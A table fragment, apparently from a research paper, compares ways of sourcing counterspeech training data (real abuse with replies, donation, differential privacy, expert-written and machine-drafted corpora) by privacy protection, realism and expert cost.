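| Real abuse with written replies | Protects counterspeakers but not those who post abuse | Little | High for messages, lower for replies | Trained writers |
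| Restricted access | Good against strangers, none against approved users | Remains | Full | Vetting and enforcement |
| Donation | Donors accept the risk; others in the conversation may not | Depends on donors | High, but only for volunteers | Recruitment |
| Differential privacy | Strong at low ε if the protected unit is a person | Remains | Keeps style better than facts | Large datasets and extra computing |
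| Expert-written corpus | Strong for users; the experts need protection | Very little | Low for hateful messages | About eight minutes of expert time per reply |
| Machine-drafted corpus | Fairly strong, but drafts may repeat web text | Little after review | Low, with more repetition | About one minute of expert time per pair |
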